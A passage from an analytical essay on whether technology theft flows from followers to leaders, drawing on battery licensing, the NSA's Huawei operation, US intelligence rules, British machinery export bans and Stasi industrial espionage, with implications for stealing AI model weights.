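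Delivery time in the payoff rule is therefore much longer for batteries. Suppose a Western company is 60 months behind and, after a theft, would need 48 months to build a plant and train its staff. Leaving k aside, the theft would save it 12 months, a fifth of the gap. The AI developer in the earlier example, 7 months behind with a delivery time of 3 months, would save 4 months, more than half of its gap. Chinese controls on production equipment and materials can lengthen delivery even when a thief has every document it needs.

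A carmaker can buy a Chinese electric car and take its battery apart, which is roughly equivalent to distilling an AI model. It would learn the battery's design and materials, but not how CATL produces millions of cells cheaply. An AI model's answers are more useful to a company trying to copy the model because it can train its own model directly on them.

### Why the followers mostly buy

Western companies are behind in batteries, but in the known cases they have tried to catch up through licences, joint ventures and public money. The payoff rule did not include the option of buying the technology. In its starting case, theft was worth $2.5 billion to the follower after costs. A licence certain to save the same five months would be worth $5 billion before fees, so the follower would prefer it at any fee below $2.5 billion. Ford can buy CATL's help, but Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in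 China. This difference probably explains much of why theft is more visible in AI.

The law also makes theft riskier for large carmakers, many of which have factories and sales in China that a Chinese court could reach. If these companies don't steal because they can get licences, attempts should become more common when Beijing refuses permission. If fear of punishment matters more, refusals should instead lead to more research and subsidy at home, and any theft should come from small companies with no assets or sales in China.

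Restraint would be the better explanation if Western companies turned down secrets they could safely use, such as files a departing CATL engineer offered them. Such refusals rarely become public, but xAI's use of OpenAI's models gives little reason to think American companies avoid copying out of principle.

If Chinese security stops foreigners from stealing battery and rare earth technology, there should be failed break-ins and arrested insiders. The Ministry of State Security is willing to publicise foreign spying, but its July 2025 warning about rare earths described smuggled metal. This suggests there haven't been many failed attempts to steal processing methods, but the evidence is weak because the ministry may keep such cases quiet to avoid revealing how it caught the thieves.

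Western theft may still be happening in secret. Leaked documents could reveal it, as could a Western plant that matched Chinese costs much sooner than its own research and licences could explain. China's continuing dominance suggests that no theft has yet closed the gap, but a factory based on stolen methods might take years to show results.

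## The NSA's entry into Huawei

Western companies that trail China in batteries have mostly tried to buy the technology they lack. The NSA, which collects foreign communications for the US government, broke into the internal network of Huawei, a telecommunications equipment maker in Shenzhen. This is the best-documented American break-in at a Chinese technology company, and it seems to have had little to do with catching up. If only the side that is behind had reason to steal, the NSA must have wanted Huawei's technology for American use, but its own documents give other reasons.

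### Operation Shotgiant

The New York Times and the German magazine Der Spiegel revealed the operation in March 2014, using documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The NSA called it Shotgiant. Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014) dates its start to the beginning of 2009, while IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, gives 2007. The earlier date may refer to planning, since the emails the NSA read date from January 2009 onwards. The reports don't give an end date.

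The NSA broke into the network at Huawei's central office in Shenzhen. Employees' email passed through that office, so the agency could read a large share of the company's messages, including those of its founder, Ren Zhengfei, and its chairwoman, Sun Yafang. It also copied a list of 1,400 customers, training documents for engineers, and the secret source code of some products. NSA staff wrote that they had "so much data that we don't know what to do with it".

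In slides from 2010, the NSA said it wanted to find out whether Huawei was intercepting communications for the Chinese government. It also wanted to use Huawei's presence abroad to get into networks of interest, including priority targets in Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Kenya and Cuba. Many of the people it was spying on communicated over Huawei equipment, so it wanted to know how to exploit that equipment. It planned to record its methods for later use against other companies that would not cooperate. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden documents reveal NSA infiltrated servers of Chinese telecom giant*, the Times reported that the agency also planned offensive cyber operations, to be carried out if the president ordered them.

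The evidence is unusually strong for a secret operation because it comes from the agency that carried it out. *The NYT on NSA's Huawei Penetration* (Goldsmith, 2014) notes that the Obama administration also asked the Times to withhold technical details, which it would have had little reason to do if the documents were fake.

Huawei said it would condemn the intrusion if the reports were true, according to the South China Morning Post's *'So much data that we don't know what to do with it'*. William Plummer, a Huawei executive, said the Americans were doing to Huawei what they had always accused China of doing through Huawei. He said that if the NSA had looked inside the company, it must know that Huawei was independent and should say so publicly. Der Spiegel found nothing in the documents showing whether the NSA had confirmed its suspicions.

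Nine years later, on 20 September 2023, China's Ministry of State Security said that NSA hackers had entered servers at Huawei's headquarters in 2009 and monitored them continuously (CGTN, 2023). Urgent Communications' *Huawei hacked by U.S., according to China spy agency* noted that the ministry didn't say how long the breach had lasted, who had discovered it or what tools the hackers had used. The ministry may have just repeated what newspapers published in 2014, so its statement adds little to those reports. In April 2025, police in Harbin accused the NSA of further attacks on Huawei and other targets, according to Chen and colleagues.

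### Huawei's technical standing

Huawei had begun as a follower. In 2003 Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, accused it of copying source code and user manuals for Cisco's routers and switches. The companies settled, and Huawei promised to change some of its software.

By the time of Shotgiant, the NSA no longer saw Huawei as just an imitator. The Intercept's *PRC Information Warfare & Huawei* (2019) reproduces an agency presentation that called the company a "leader in next generation telecommunications networks". The presentation listed 45,000 research and development staff and 2008 revenue of $23 billion, 65% of it from outside China. PBS NewsHour reported that a few years later Jim Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that Cisco, unlike its foreign competitors, could not install advanced 4G mobile networks.

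So the United States was behind in at least one important part of the field, and the NSA could also have taken source code to help it catch up. But the slides show no plan to build American networks from the code. And if Cisco couldn't install 4G networks, it is unclear which American company would have been ready to use Huawei's methods. The case is therefore good evidence that a country will steal for reasons other than catching up, though it is not a clear example of a leader stealing from a follower.

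### Why a leader would steal

A government might break into a foreign technology company to catch up with it, measure its progress, find weaknesses in equipment that other people use, or prepare sabotage. Only catching up requires the company to know something the government doesn't.

The NSA's best-documented motive for entering Huawei was to find weaknesses in its products. John Bumgarner of the U.S. Cyber Consequences Unit, a research institute, told IEEE Spectrum that the NSA would have analysed the source code for back doors that Huawei had planted and for unknown flaws that the agency could use. According to a leaked NSA catalogue, the agency already had back doors for some Huawei routers and firewalls by 2008. One of them, Headwater, sat in the first code a router runs when it starts up and let the NSA monitor the traffic passing through. Huawei was valuable to the agency because of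 its customers, and a mediocre router would have been just as useful if the Iranian officials the NSA wanted to monitor had relied on it.

The NSA also wanted to assess a rival. Its slides list Huawei's research facilities and supply chain as gaps in its knowledge, and intelligence on the company's plans and intentions as a mark of success. Some of this spying was defensive. The presentation in The Intercept describes how Mitsubishi, hired in 2008 to upgrade a transatlantic cable, passed the work to Huawei, which installed its own router. A government whose communications run through a foreign company's equipment has reason to investigate that company, regardless of which country has the better technology.

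The evidence on sabotage is thinner. The Times report mentions offensive operations only as something the president could order. But an agency can often use access it gained for spying to carry out sabotage later, without a separate break-in.

The payoff rule used so far counts only the months of progress that a thief saves, so it needs another term for these motives:

p × (v × months saved + s) > c

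Here s is the value of everything the thief gains besides faster progress, such as warning of a rival's plans or access to its customers' networks. A leader with nothing to learn saves no months, so the condition becomes p × s > c. At the earlier illustrative cost of $0.5 billion, a break-in with a 0.6 chance of success is worthwhile if s is above about $0.83 billion. Against a well-guarded rival, where the chance is 0.2, s must be above $2.5 billion.

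The value of s doesn't fall steadily as a country's lead grows. Knowing a rival's progress matters most when the rival is close behind, because an error of a few months matters little to a leader that is years ahead. Access to a rival's customers becomes more valuable as the rival sells more, even if its products remain inferior.

Huawei kept its source code secret, but an agency looking for flaws in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro can download the weights. The agency would have to steal to learn about models that Chinese laboratories have not released, and American officials have reason to want that information even while the United States is still ahead.

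### The rule against stealing for companies

American officials defended the operation by distinguishing spying for national security from stealing for business. Caitlin Hayden, a White House spokeswoman, said the government did not pass intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive. This rule is set out mainly in two presidential orders on signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting communications and other electronic data.

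Two months before the Huawei reports, the White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), known as PPD-28, let agencies collect foreign trade secrets only for reasons of national security, whether America's own or that of a friendly country. It ruled out collecting them to give American companies a commercial advantage. A footnote adds that looking for sanctions violations, or for a foreign government's influence over a company, does not count as seeking such an advantage. The White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) restated the rule under President Joe Biden.

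The rule restricts the purpose of a theft rather than the type of information taken, so an agency may copy even a Chinese company's most valuable trade secret if it needs that secret for national security. The orders also cover only signals intelligence, so neither would obviously apply if a Chinese engineer recruited by the CIA carried files out on a memory stick. Congress has not filled the gap. The Economic Espionage Act, under which prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, exempts otherwise lawful activity by the American government.

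Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, called the American distinction "self-serving hairsplitting". It is self-serving, because a country with many valuable trade secrets and strong spy agencies benefits when everyone agrees not to steal trade secrets for profit but still accepts other spying. But the rule does forbid stealing a design and giving it to a factory at home, which other governments have been willing to do.

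The NSA's reasons for entering Huawei show how hard it is to separate spying for national security from spying for commercial gain. According to the agency's slides, the design, deployment and market expansion of Huawei's products affected its access to communications. Der Spiegel reports that the agency also worried about Chinese efforts to make Western network companies "less relevant". If sales of American equipment help American spies, the commercial success of companies like Cisco becomes a national-security interest.

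### The 2015 understanding

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. China had accepted the American distinction, at least on paper. The understanding was a political promise with no inspections or agreed penalties. It left each side free to hack for military and political intelligence, and it did not cover employees who steal without hacking.

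The evidence on Chinese compliance is mixed. In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a sharp drop in break-ins by groups it linked to China. But the drop had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the announcement, so the understanding can't have been the only cause. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies, which it said they ran in association with the Ministry of State Security. American officials said the campaign breached the understanding. The men have not stood trial, so no court has tested the charges.

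The White House (2025) still described China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government and private networks. That description includes spying that the understanding permits, which makes it weaker evidence that China broke the understanding.

The 2014 reports on Shotgiant contain no sign that the NSA gave Huawei's source code to Cisco or anyone else. Snowden leaked documents on many subjects, and evidence of such a transfer would have been a major story, so its absence is some evidence that none took place up to 2013. There is less public evidence for later years. MLex's *PCLOB staff finds US implemented proper intelligence policies* (2025) reports that staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the agencies had properly implemented Order 14086. But the staff reviewed the whole order, which mostly concerns personal data.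 The CNCERT accusations described in the previous section, even if true, would show that a theft took place but not that an American company profited from it.

### Whether the rule would hold if America trailed in AI

If a Chinese laboratory had an unreleased model well ahead of anything in the United States, its weights would be the company's most valuable secret, but they could also be used to find flaws in American networks or plan military operations. Executive Order 14086 allows intelligence collection to understand foreign organisations that may threaten national security and to protect against cyber threats. Either reason would probably be enough to justify stealing the model. It is harder to say what an agency could do with it afterwards.

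| Use of the stolen weights | Likely position under Order 14086 |
|---|---|
| Test how well the model can hack or help design weapons | Allowed |
| Look for flaws in Chinese systems that rely on the model | Allowed |
| Run the model for American intelligence analysts | Probably allowed, since no company gains |
| Show its methods to an American laboratory that builds models for the military | Unclear, since the laboratory could use them in its commercial models too |
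| Give it to an American laboratory to help it win back customers | Forbidden |

The unclear case is also the most likely one, because the American government depends on private laboratories for its best models. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells security agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). It directs senior officials, including the head of the NSA, to help those companies prevent theft of their models. A government that already treats American companies' model weights as a security asset will find it easy to see Chinese weights as a target.

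The rule has been surprisingly durable. Trump kept PPD-28 in his first term, according to Emptywheel's *Did Trump Modify PPD-28 Last Year Before Retaining It?* (2018), and Biden renewed the rule. Presidents also have a commercial reason to leave Order 14086 alone, because the agreement that lets companies move personal data from the European Union to the United States depends on it. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, that agreement was still in force in mid-2026, and Microsoft had joined a court case to defend it. But European judges care about Europeans' privacy, so they might not object if a president changed only the sentence on trade secrets.

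Practical problems may restrain an American agency more than the order does. It would have to choose which of several competing laboratories to help, and the others would complain. If it helped all of them, thousands of people might learn where the methods came from. Many of those people are foreign nationals, and the companies could lose customers abroad if this leaked. An agency could avoid much of this by passing on a short hint about a training method instead of a file of weights, and the hint would be very hard to trace.

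The legal protection is weak. Lawfare describes the data agreement as resting on a revocable executive order and a shaky oversight board. In January 2025 the privacy campaigner Max Schrems doubted that Trump would keep the order, which Schrems believed the Europeans had forced on Washington (Fortune, 2025), but the order survived. The president can also secretly add to the list of legitimate objectives if he decides that publishing the change would endanger national security.

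More importantly, the rule has never been tested while the United States was behind. Since 2014 the country has led in AI and most software, so it has given up little by banning theft for its companies. The Quadrennial Intelligence Community Review of 2009, a secret planning exercise that Snowden also leaked, describes a future in which foreign companies have overtaken American ones in technology. For that case, American planners proposed gathering proprietary information by several means, including hacking, and in one example the agencies then considered whether their findings would be useful to American industry. The office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that the review was not a statement of policy. Even so, it is evidence that officials expected more pressure to steal for companies if the country fell behind. When Michael Ellis promised in 2025 that the CIA would help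 American companies keep their technological advantage, they were still ahead in AI.

If the United States trailed in AI, it would therefore probably try to take Chinese weights, and it could do so without changing the rule. The rule might still stop an agency from giving the weights to a favoured company for purely commercial use, but it would be much less likely to do so if officials described the transfer as work for the military.

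## Britain and the United States as the industrial lead changed hands

In the decades after independence, when the United States was far behind Britain in manufacturing, American merchants and some officials broke British law to take British textile technology. By 1900 the United States was the larger manufacturer. Because both were fairly open societies throughout, we can see how the change of lead affected copying without having to account for a closed rival.

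### Britain's export and emigration laws

In the 1690s, Parliament banned the export of stocking frames, which are knitting machines. In 1718 it began to punish people who recruited British artisans to work abroad. Parliament passed most of the later statutes listed in *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) between 1774 and 1786, as machines took over cotton spinning.

A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, lists the penalties. A recruiter faced a fine of £500 per artisan and a year in prison, rising to £1,000 per artisan and two years for a second offence. Anyone who loaded banned tools onto a ship bound for a foreign port lost the tools and was fined £200. Later acts extended this to cotton, iron and steel machinery, and to models or plans of it. Customs officers received half the proceeds from the sale of tools they seized, and lost their posts if they knowingly let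 tools through. An artisan abroad who did not come home within six months of an official warning forfeited his property in Britain and could no longer inherit any.

Courts sometimes imposed these penalties. Kirklees Cousins' *A Case of Industrial Espionage?*, from a local history site, describes how a York court convicted a man named Dobson in 1803 of recruiting artisans to work abroad. The court fined him £500 and imprisoned him for a year, and a second court added another year for taking models of machines.

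But the laws were easy to evade. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, a record of parliamentary debates, one speaker said in 1824 that any artisan could leave if he was willing to swear a false oath at the customs house. Jeremy found a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, a Sheffield cutler. When officials in Boston asked Mearbeck how he had left England without perjury, he answered with a line of satirical verse that blames a false oath on the man who demands it. The officials laughed and wrote it down.

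The rules also contradicted each other. It was illegal to send plans of a cotton machine abroad, but the MP Joseph Hume pointed out that any foreigner could get a copy of a British patent specification from the Patent Office, take it home and hire English workmen to build the machine. According to Hume's speech to the Commons in February 1825, recorded in Hansard, customs officers had testified that they found it very hard to tell banned machinery from permitted machinery.

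### How Americans got the machines

In 1787 British authorities seized a trunk of models and drawings of industrial machinery that Andrew Mitchell had loaded onto a ship. He escaped to Denmark. According to The World's *The US complains that others steal its technology* (2014), Mitchell was working for Tench Coxe, a Pennsylvania businessman and ally of Alexander Hamilton, soon to be the first Treasury secretary. The Globalist's *A U.S. Technology Double Standard?* describes how another American, Thomas Digges, travelled through England and Ireland looking for artisans willing to emigrate with their machinery.

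People who smuggled machines out of Britain also needed someone who could assemble them. The historian Doron Ben-Atar, interviewed in BackStory's *Piracy and Progress*, says that an English merchant, Benjamin Phillips, shipped a cotton machine and three spinning machines to Philadelphia labelled as Wedgwood china. Phillips died, and nobody in Philadelphia could put them together. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 20* describes what are probably the same machines. A Philadelphia buyer acquired them in 1783, and they went back to England in 1787 because they were difficult to assemble.

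Samuel Slater brought the missing skill to America. He had spent nearly seven years as an apprentice in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery, and several American states were offering rewards for the design, according to American Heritage's *1790 Two Hundred Years Ago*. The writer Christopher Klein says Slater sailed for America in 1789 posing as a farmhand, having memorized the details. The following year he opened a water-powered spinning mill in Rhode Island with local partners. Arkwright had patented his spinning frame in 1769, so establishing it in America took 21 years and required a trained supervisor.

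Francis Cabot Lowell, a rich Boston merchant, went to Britain in 1810, officially for his health. He seemed too frail to be a threat, and mill owners in Manchester and Scotland showed him around. He reportedly wrote notes at night, though Ben-Atar says he doesn't know whether that is true. Back in Massachusetts, Lowell and a skilled mechanic built their own version of the power loom. After he died, his partners built a textile city and named it after him.

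### Official encouragement and its limits

Hamilton's *Report on Manufactures* of 1791 urged the United States to reward people who brought in "improvements and secrets of extraordinary value" from abroad, and state governments paid for smuggled machines, according to The New Yorker. The federal government was supposed to grant patents only for original inventions, but it also granted them for technology that Americans had taken from Britain.

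George Parkinson received a patent in 1791 for a flax-spinning machine that barely improved on Arkwright's original. *Intellectual Property Law and History* recounts that Parkinson advertised it as containing "the original mechanism". The United States also paid for his family to emigrate. From 1793 only American citizens could obtain a U.S. patent, so a British inventor had no legal way to stop an American from copying him.

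Ben-Atar has called Hamilton's campaign state-sanctioned flouting of British law, but the government was divided. When Virginia asked George Washington to help bring over a British wool manufacturer, he declined because he had heard that exporting the machines was a felony. In his letter of 13 January 1791, printed in *The Writings of George Washington, vol. XII (1790-1794)*, he wrote that it would be undignified for a president "in a clandestine manner to entice the subjects of another nation" to break its laws. The secretary of state and the attorney general agreed. But Washington left Virginia free to pursue the project, so he objected mainly to his own involvement.

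Congress adopted nearly all of Hamilton's proposed tariffs but not his subsidies, according to *The Aftermath of Hamilton's "Report on Manufactures"*. Private profit probably did more than federal policy to attract people like Slater.

Americans also wanted to guard technology almost as soon as they had it. After the machines went back to England in 1787, members of a Pennsylvania manufacturing society asked the state legislature to forbid such exports and to discourage trained workmen from leaving. Hamilton suggested similar export bans in his report. In *Trade Secrets*, Ben-Atar (2004) describes how the early republic encouraged smuggling while setting new standards of protection for inventions. The American proposals, like China's draft controls on AI, came before the country had taken the lead.

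### Why Britain stopped guarding its machines

Britain lifted its restrictions on the emigration of artisans in 1824 and on machinery exports in 1843. It was the world's leading industrial country on both dates, which counts against any theory that leaders always become more guarded.

One reason for repeal was that the laws didn't work. In May 1824, Hansard recorded a Commons committee's finding that many able artisans had gone abroad anyway and that it was hard to imagine any law that could stop them. The committee also thought the restrictions unjust because a workman could not take his skill abroad while a rich man could take his capital. Some artisans stayed abroad because they feared punishment if they came home, so the law prolonged the loss it was meant to prevent. William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade, and other followers of Adam Smith readily supported repeal, according to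 *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history.

The committee put off a decision on machinery, and for nearly two decades the Board of Trade licensed some exports and refused others. In a February 1841 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, the Manchester MP Mark Philips said that anyone could export steam engines and many tools, but machines for preparing fibres needed a licence and those for the later stages of spinning were still banned. Legal machinery exports had risen from £60,028 in 1831 to £387,096 in 1840. One exporter boasted of shipping 500 banned cloth-shearing parts as "chaff cutters".

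Philips also quoted a pamphlet in which machine-makers wrote that smugglers charged an average premium of 25% to get all the machinery for a cotton mill out of the country. That gives a rough idea of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a smuggler paid £100 for a machine and collected £125 only if it arrived. He would break even if four shipments in five got through, since 0.8 × £125 = £100. He also had expenses and wanted a profit, so the true rate was probably higher. The machine-makers may have understated the premium, since they had an interest in making the ban look useless, but even a premium of 50% would imply that about two-thirds of shipments arrived.

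By then the ban was also creating competitors. William Gladstone, the minister responsible for the repeal bill, told the Commons on 10 August 1843 (Hansard, *House Of Commons*) that Belgium's machinery exports had risen from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, a year of unusual speculation. He mentioned an Italian who would have bought machinery in England but ordered it from Belgium because of the prohibition. Makers in Zurich, by contrast, had stopped building cotton machinery once Britain relaxed its controls on it.

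Gladstone then calculated how little the ban still did for British mills. A foreign mill owner paid 20% to 30% more for a machine than a British one. If he could import it legally from Britain, he would pay about 10% for carriage and 10% to 15% in import duty, so repeal would save him only 5% to 10% of the machine's price. Machinery made up about 5% of the cost of the finished cloth:

5% × 5% = 0.25%, and 5% × 10% = 0.5%

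Britain was therefore giving up a large export trade to make foreign cloth at most half a percent more expensive. His figures were rough and left out any difference in quality between British and foreign machines, which was what worried his opponents. He was also arguing for his own bill. One MP, Sheppard, said repeal would deprive Britain of the advantages of its superior machinery, according to Hansard for the following day. Another thought the government could stop smuggling by making manufacturers register every machine they built. Parliament had never tried this, so the claim that no ban could work was stronger than the evidence for it.

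Domestic interests affected when Britain relaxed its ban on machinery exports. In 1826 Huskisson still warned that unrestricted exports could do considerable mischief, and said the government had allowed exports where manufacturers saw no harm to themselves (Hansard for 11 May). The mathematician Charles Babbage, in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, said the ban sacrificed the machine-makers to other manufacturers. By 1843 the machine-makers were better organised, and most cotton and wool manufacturers no longer objected to export licences. Flax spinners did object, and the government kept their machinery out of the licensing system until the ban ended. British mills had only adopted a much better method of spinning fine flax in the 1820s, so the ban lasted longest in one of the branches where Britain had a recent advance to protect.

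This suggests that a leader guards what its rivals don't yet have, rather than everything it does well. Cotton-spinning machinery was a secret in the 1780s but no longer in 1843. China's current controls on battery cathode methods cover know-how that foreign companies still lack, so they resemble the British laws of the 1780s more than those Gladstone abolished.

### American law as the country caught up

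The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing output. The table sets his estimates beside the main changes in policy.

| Year | British share | American share | Policy changes in the surrounding decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 4.3% | 0.8% | Britain tightens its export bans (1774–86); the United States limits patents to citizens (1793) |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 2.4% | Britain frees artisans (1824) and machinery (1843); foreigners can get American patents for a higher fee (1836) |
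| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% | The United States charges most foreigners the same patent fee as citizens (1861) |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | The United States joins the main international patent treaty (1887) |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | The United States grants copyright to foreign authors (1891) |

On this measure the lead changed hands between 1880 and 1900, but the average American factory worker probably already produced about twice as much as a British one around 1870. There was therefore no single year in which the United States went from follower to leader. American manufacturers had more land, wood and water power and fewer skilled men, so they adopted machines that saved labour.

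Under the 1836 patent act, a US citizen paid $30 for a patent, most foreigners $300 and British subjects $500. Congress ended this discrimination in 1861 for every country that treated Americans equally. By then American companies were selling revolvers, sewing machines and machine tools abroad and wanted patent protection there. The United States still had barely a third of Britain's share of world manufacturing, so its law changed as it became a producer of inventions, before it took the overall industrial lead.

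Copyright took longer. Until 1891, American publishers could reprint British books without paying the author, and Charles Dickens complained about this on his American tour in 1842. The 1891 act gave foreign authors copyright if their own countries protected Americans, but only for books typeset in the United States, a condition that won over the printers. American authors had campaigned for the law because they found it hard to compete with royalty-free British novels. Their campaign fits the idea that countries start respecting foreign property once they have their own to protect. But the act concerned books, not industrial methods, and the bargain with the printers explains its date better than the country's rank in manufacturing does.

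Accounts differ on how much the earlier copying contributed to the American rise. History News Network's *The Real History of Intellectual Piracy* acknowledges plenty of piracy but attributes American dominance in the twentieth century to opening technology markets to a much wider range of people. The World dates the end of the campaign for foreign technology to the early nineteenth century, when American inventors were producing more of their own. Some of that decline was only a change in what counted as illegal, because after 1824 a Lancashire mechanic who moved to Massachusetts with the same knowledge as Slater was no longer breaking any law.

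### British interest in American methods

British manufacturers and officials did study American industry, and they started long before it outgrew Britain's. American gunmakers showed rifles with interchangeable parts at the Great Exhibition in London in 1851. In 1854 a British government committee toured American armouries and factories, then bought a large set of American machines for the army's rifle works at Enfield. Half a century later the businessman Alfred Mosely took a group of British trade unionists to the United States to find out why its industry was so productive.

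The British did not have to steal anything. The American government let foreign officers into its armoury at Springfield, American toolmakers were happy to sell, and the American company Singer built its own sewing machine factories in Scotland. Buying was easier than stealing, as it is for Western carmakers that want Chinese batteries. The direction of learning in firearms therefore reversed, as the position explanation predicts, but the direction of theft did not.

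### What determined the direction

Between about 1780 and 1820, Britain guarded its technology more closely than the United States did. It had heavy penalties for exporting machines and recruiting artisans, while the United States had no comparable national laws. Yet illicit copying ran overwhelmingly from Britain to America, because American mills had little that a British manufacturer would want. This is the clearest case so far against the view that technology leaks from whichever side guards it less. Weak enforcement of Britain's laws made its technology easier to take, but it can't explain why so little went the other way.

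Migration complicates the comparison. Skilled British workers moved to the United States for higher wages and cheap land, and took their knowledge with them. They would have gone in large numbers even if British and American factories had been equally good, and they kept going after American industry had overtaken Britain's. Americans who learned a valuable method at home had much less reason to move to Britain. Part of the flow of knowledge to the United States was therefore a result of ordinary emigration, even though it looks like a follower copying a leader.

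Technology also spread slowly, which makes any reversal in who copied whom harder to see. An American invented ring spinning, a simpler way to spin cotton, in the late 1820s, but most Lancashire mills still preferred their older machines in 1900 because those suited their fine yarns and skilled workers. A historian who counted only what British mills copied could therefore underestimate what American technology had to offer them.

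The order of events also gives little support to the idea that countries tighten controls on their technology when they take the industrial lead and loosen them when they lose it. Britain lifted its restrictions about half a century before the United States passed it in manufacturing output. After taking the lead, the United States did not ban machinery exports or the emigration of mechanics, and relied mostly on patents to protect its inventions. It adopted comprehensive peacetime export controls only in 1949, mainly to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc.

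## East German industrial espionage and the value of theft to a follower

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies barred the Soviet bloc from buying a growing list of advanced goods, and East Germany came to rely on stealing Western technology. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept detailed records of what its informants delivered. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) compared those records with productivity in East and West German industry to measure the value of the theft.

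East Germany was both behind the West and more closed, so this case can't show whether theft runs one way because of who leads or because of who is less guarded. Western agencies spied mainly for political and military purposes, and a Stasi general later boasted that about 90% of the West's sources in East Germany were double agents. Technology therefore moved almost entirely from West to East, as either explanation predicts. But the records can help show whether theft is worth more to a follower that is further behind.

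### The Stasi's records

Between 1968 and 1989, the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants in the West. Many were engineers or other mid-ranking employees. Half of the informants delivered four items or fewer. The most productive, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and delivered 5,344.

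Evaluators described each item with keywords, then passed the material to state enterprises and research institutes that might use it. Enterprises could also request specific material. In November 1986, the optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip, and informants supplied some of them within two years.

Glitz and Meyersson matched as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industrial sectors. An item tagged "microelectronics" and "chemistry" counted once for electronics and once for chemicals. Nearly a fifth of the items matched no sector. Computers and electronics had 100,279 items, three times as many as chemicals, the next largest sector.

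### Linking the spying to productivity

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. If a factory makes more goods with the same workers and machines, its productivity has risen. Glitz and Meyersson estimated it for each sector in both countries from 1970 to 1989, then asked whether the West German advantage shrank after the Stasi had received a lot of information about a sector. In simplified form, their equation is

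change in ln(W/E) over the next three years = ρ × (items received in the past three years ÷ East German output) + η × (difference in patenting) − θ × ln(W/E) + sector effect + year effect

where W and E are West and East German productivity. The sector effect removes anything lasting about an industry, and the year effect removes events that affected all industries at once. Patent applications stand in for each country's own research. The third term allows for the tendency of wide gaps to close without any spying. A negative ρ means that spying narrowed the gap.

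The estimate of ρ was −0.049. A typical difference in spying (one standard deviation) was 1.4 items per million euros of output, and an increase of that size narrowed the gap by 1.4 × 0.049 = 0.069, or about 7%, over three years.

### Whether the spying caused the gains

The Stasi did not choose its targets at random. The estimate of how much its spying helped is too high if it concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, and too low if it concentrated on industries that were about to fall behind. The estimate would also be too low if a burst of West German invention widened the gap and gave the spies more to steal.

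Glitz and Meyersson tried to avoid this problem in two ways. First, they used only informants already active in 1970 and assumed that each kept covering the same industries in the same proportions, so that later changes in the Stasi's priorities could not affect the result. This gave an estimate of −0.066. Second, they looked at productive informants who stopped reporting, for example because they retired or lost their jobs, and treated the sudden loss of information as a kind of accident. This gave −0.121. Both results suggest that the simple estimate is, if anything, too small in magnitude.

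These two results are weaker than they first seem. In the online appendix to the published version, Glitz and Meyersson applied a statistical test suited to a sample of only 16 sectors. Under that test, chance alone would produce an effect as large as the first about 23% of the time and one as large as the second about 14% of the time, which is too often for most economists to accept either result. The simple estimate passed the test, but it depends on how one measures the amount of spying. It held up when they divided the number of items by output in a different year, but not when they divided by the number of workers or used the raw count.

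Two other checks are more reassuring. Information that only East Germany received should not have helped other countries catch up with West Germany, and Glitz and Meyersson found no clear sign that it did in 18 other developed economies. They also found that the gap narrowed because East German productivity grew faster, while West German growth hardly changed. The spying probably helped East German industry, but how much it helped is uncertain.

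### How much wider the gap would have been

In 1989 West German industry was about 2.89 times as productive as East German industry. In the 2017 version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson calculated that without espionage this ratio would have been 6.3% higher, or 2.89 × 1.063 = 3.07. The West German advantage would have been about 207% instead of 189%. Their wording, that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger, is misleading.

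The estimate later grew. Another version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* estimated that the gap would have been 9.5% larger without spying. In the final article in the American Economic Review, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) concluded that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower without spying. The 2017 figure, measured the same way, is 5.9%. The estimate of ρ barely changed between these two versions, so the increase probably comes mostly from how Glitz and Meyersson simulated an East Germany without spies. In every version, the theft helped noticeably but left most of the gap in place.

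The spying was also cheap. The 2017 calculation implies that it added about 4.6 billion euros, in 1995 prices, to East German industrial output in 1988. The last head of the foreign intelligence branch put its yearly operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. This leaves out what factories spent on using the material, but the theft would still have paid if the total cost had been many times higher.

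Most of the benefit seems to have come from a small number of items. From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received, and it rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". Glitz and Meyersson found by far the largest effect for these items, and no detectable effect for the "average" and "valuable" items that made up most of the rest. The grades are an imperfect guide, though, since items the Stasi considered poor also seemed to help.

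### Returns by distance from the frontier

Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the starting gap and found that the Stasi's information was least useful where East German industry was furthest behind. A follower therefore does not always gain more from theft the further behind it is.

| Starting gap with West Germany | Change in the log gap for each extra item per million euros of output |
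|---|---|
| Smallest | −0.388 |
| Second smallest | −0.128 |
| Second largest | −0.065 |
| Largest | −0.032 (not distinguishable from zero) |

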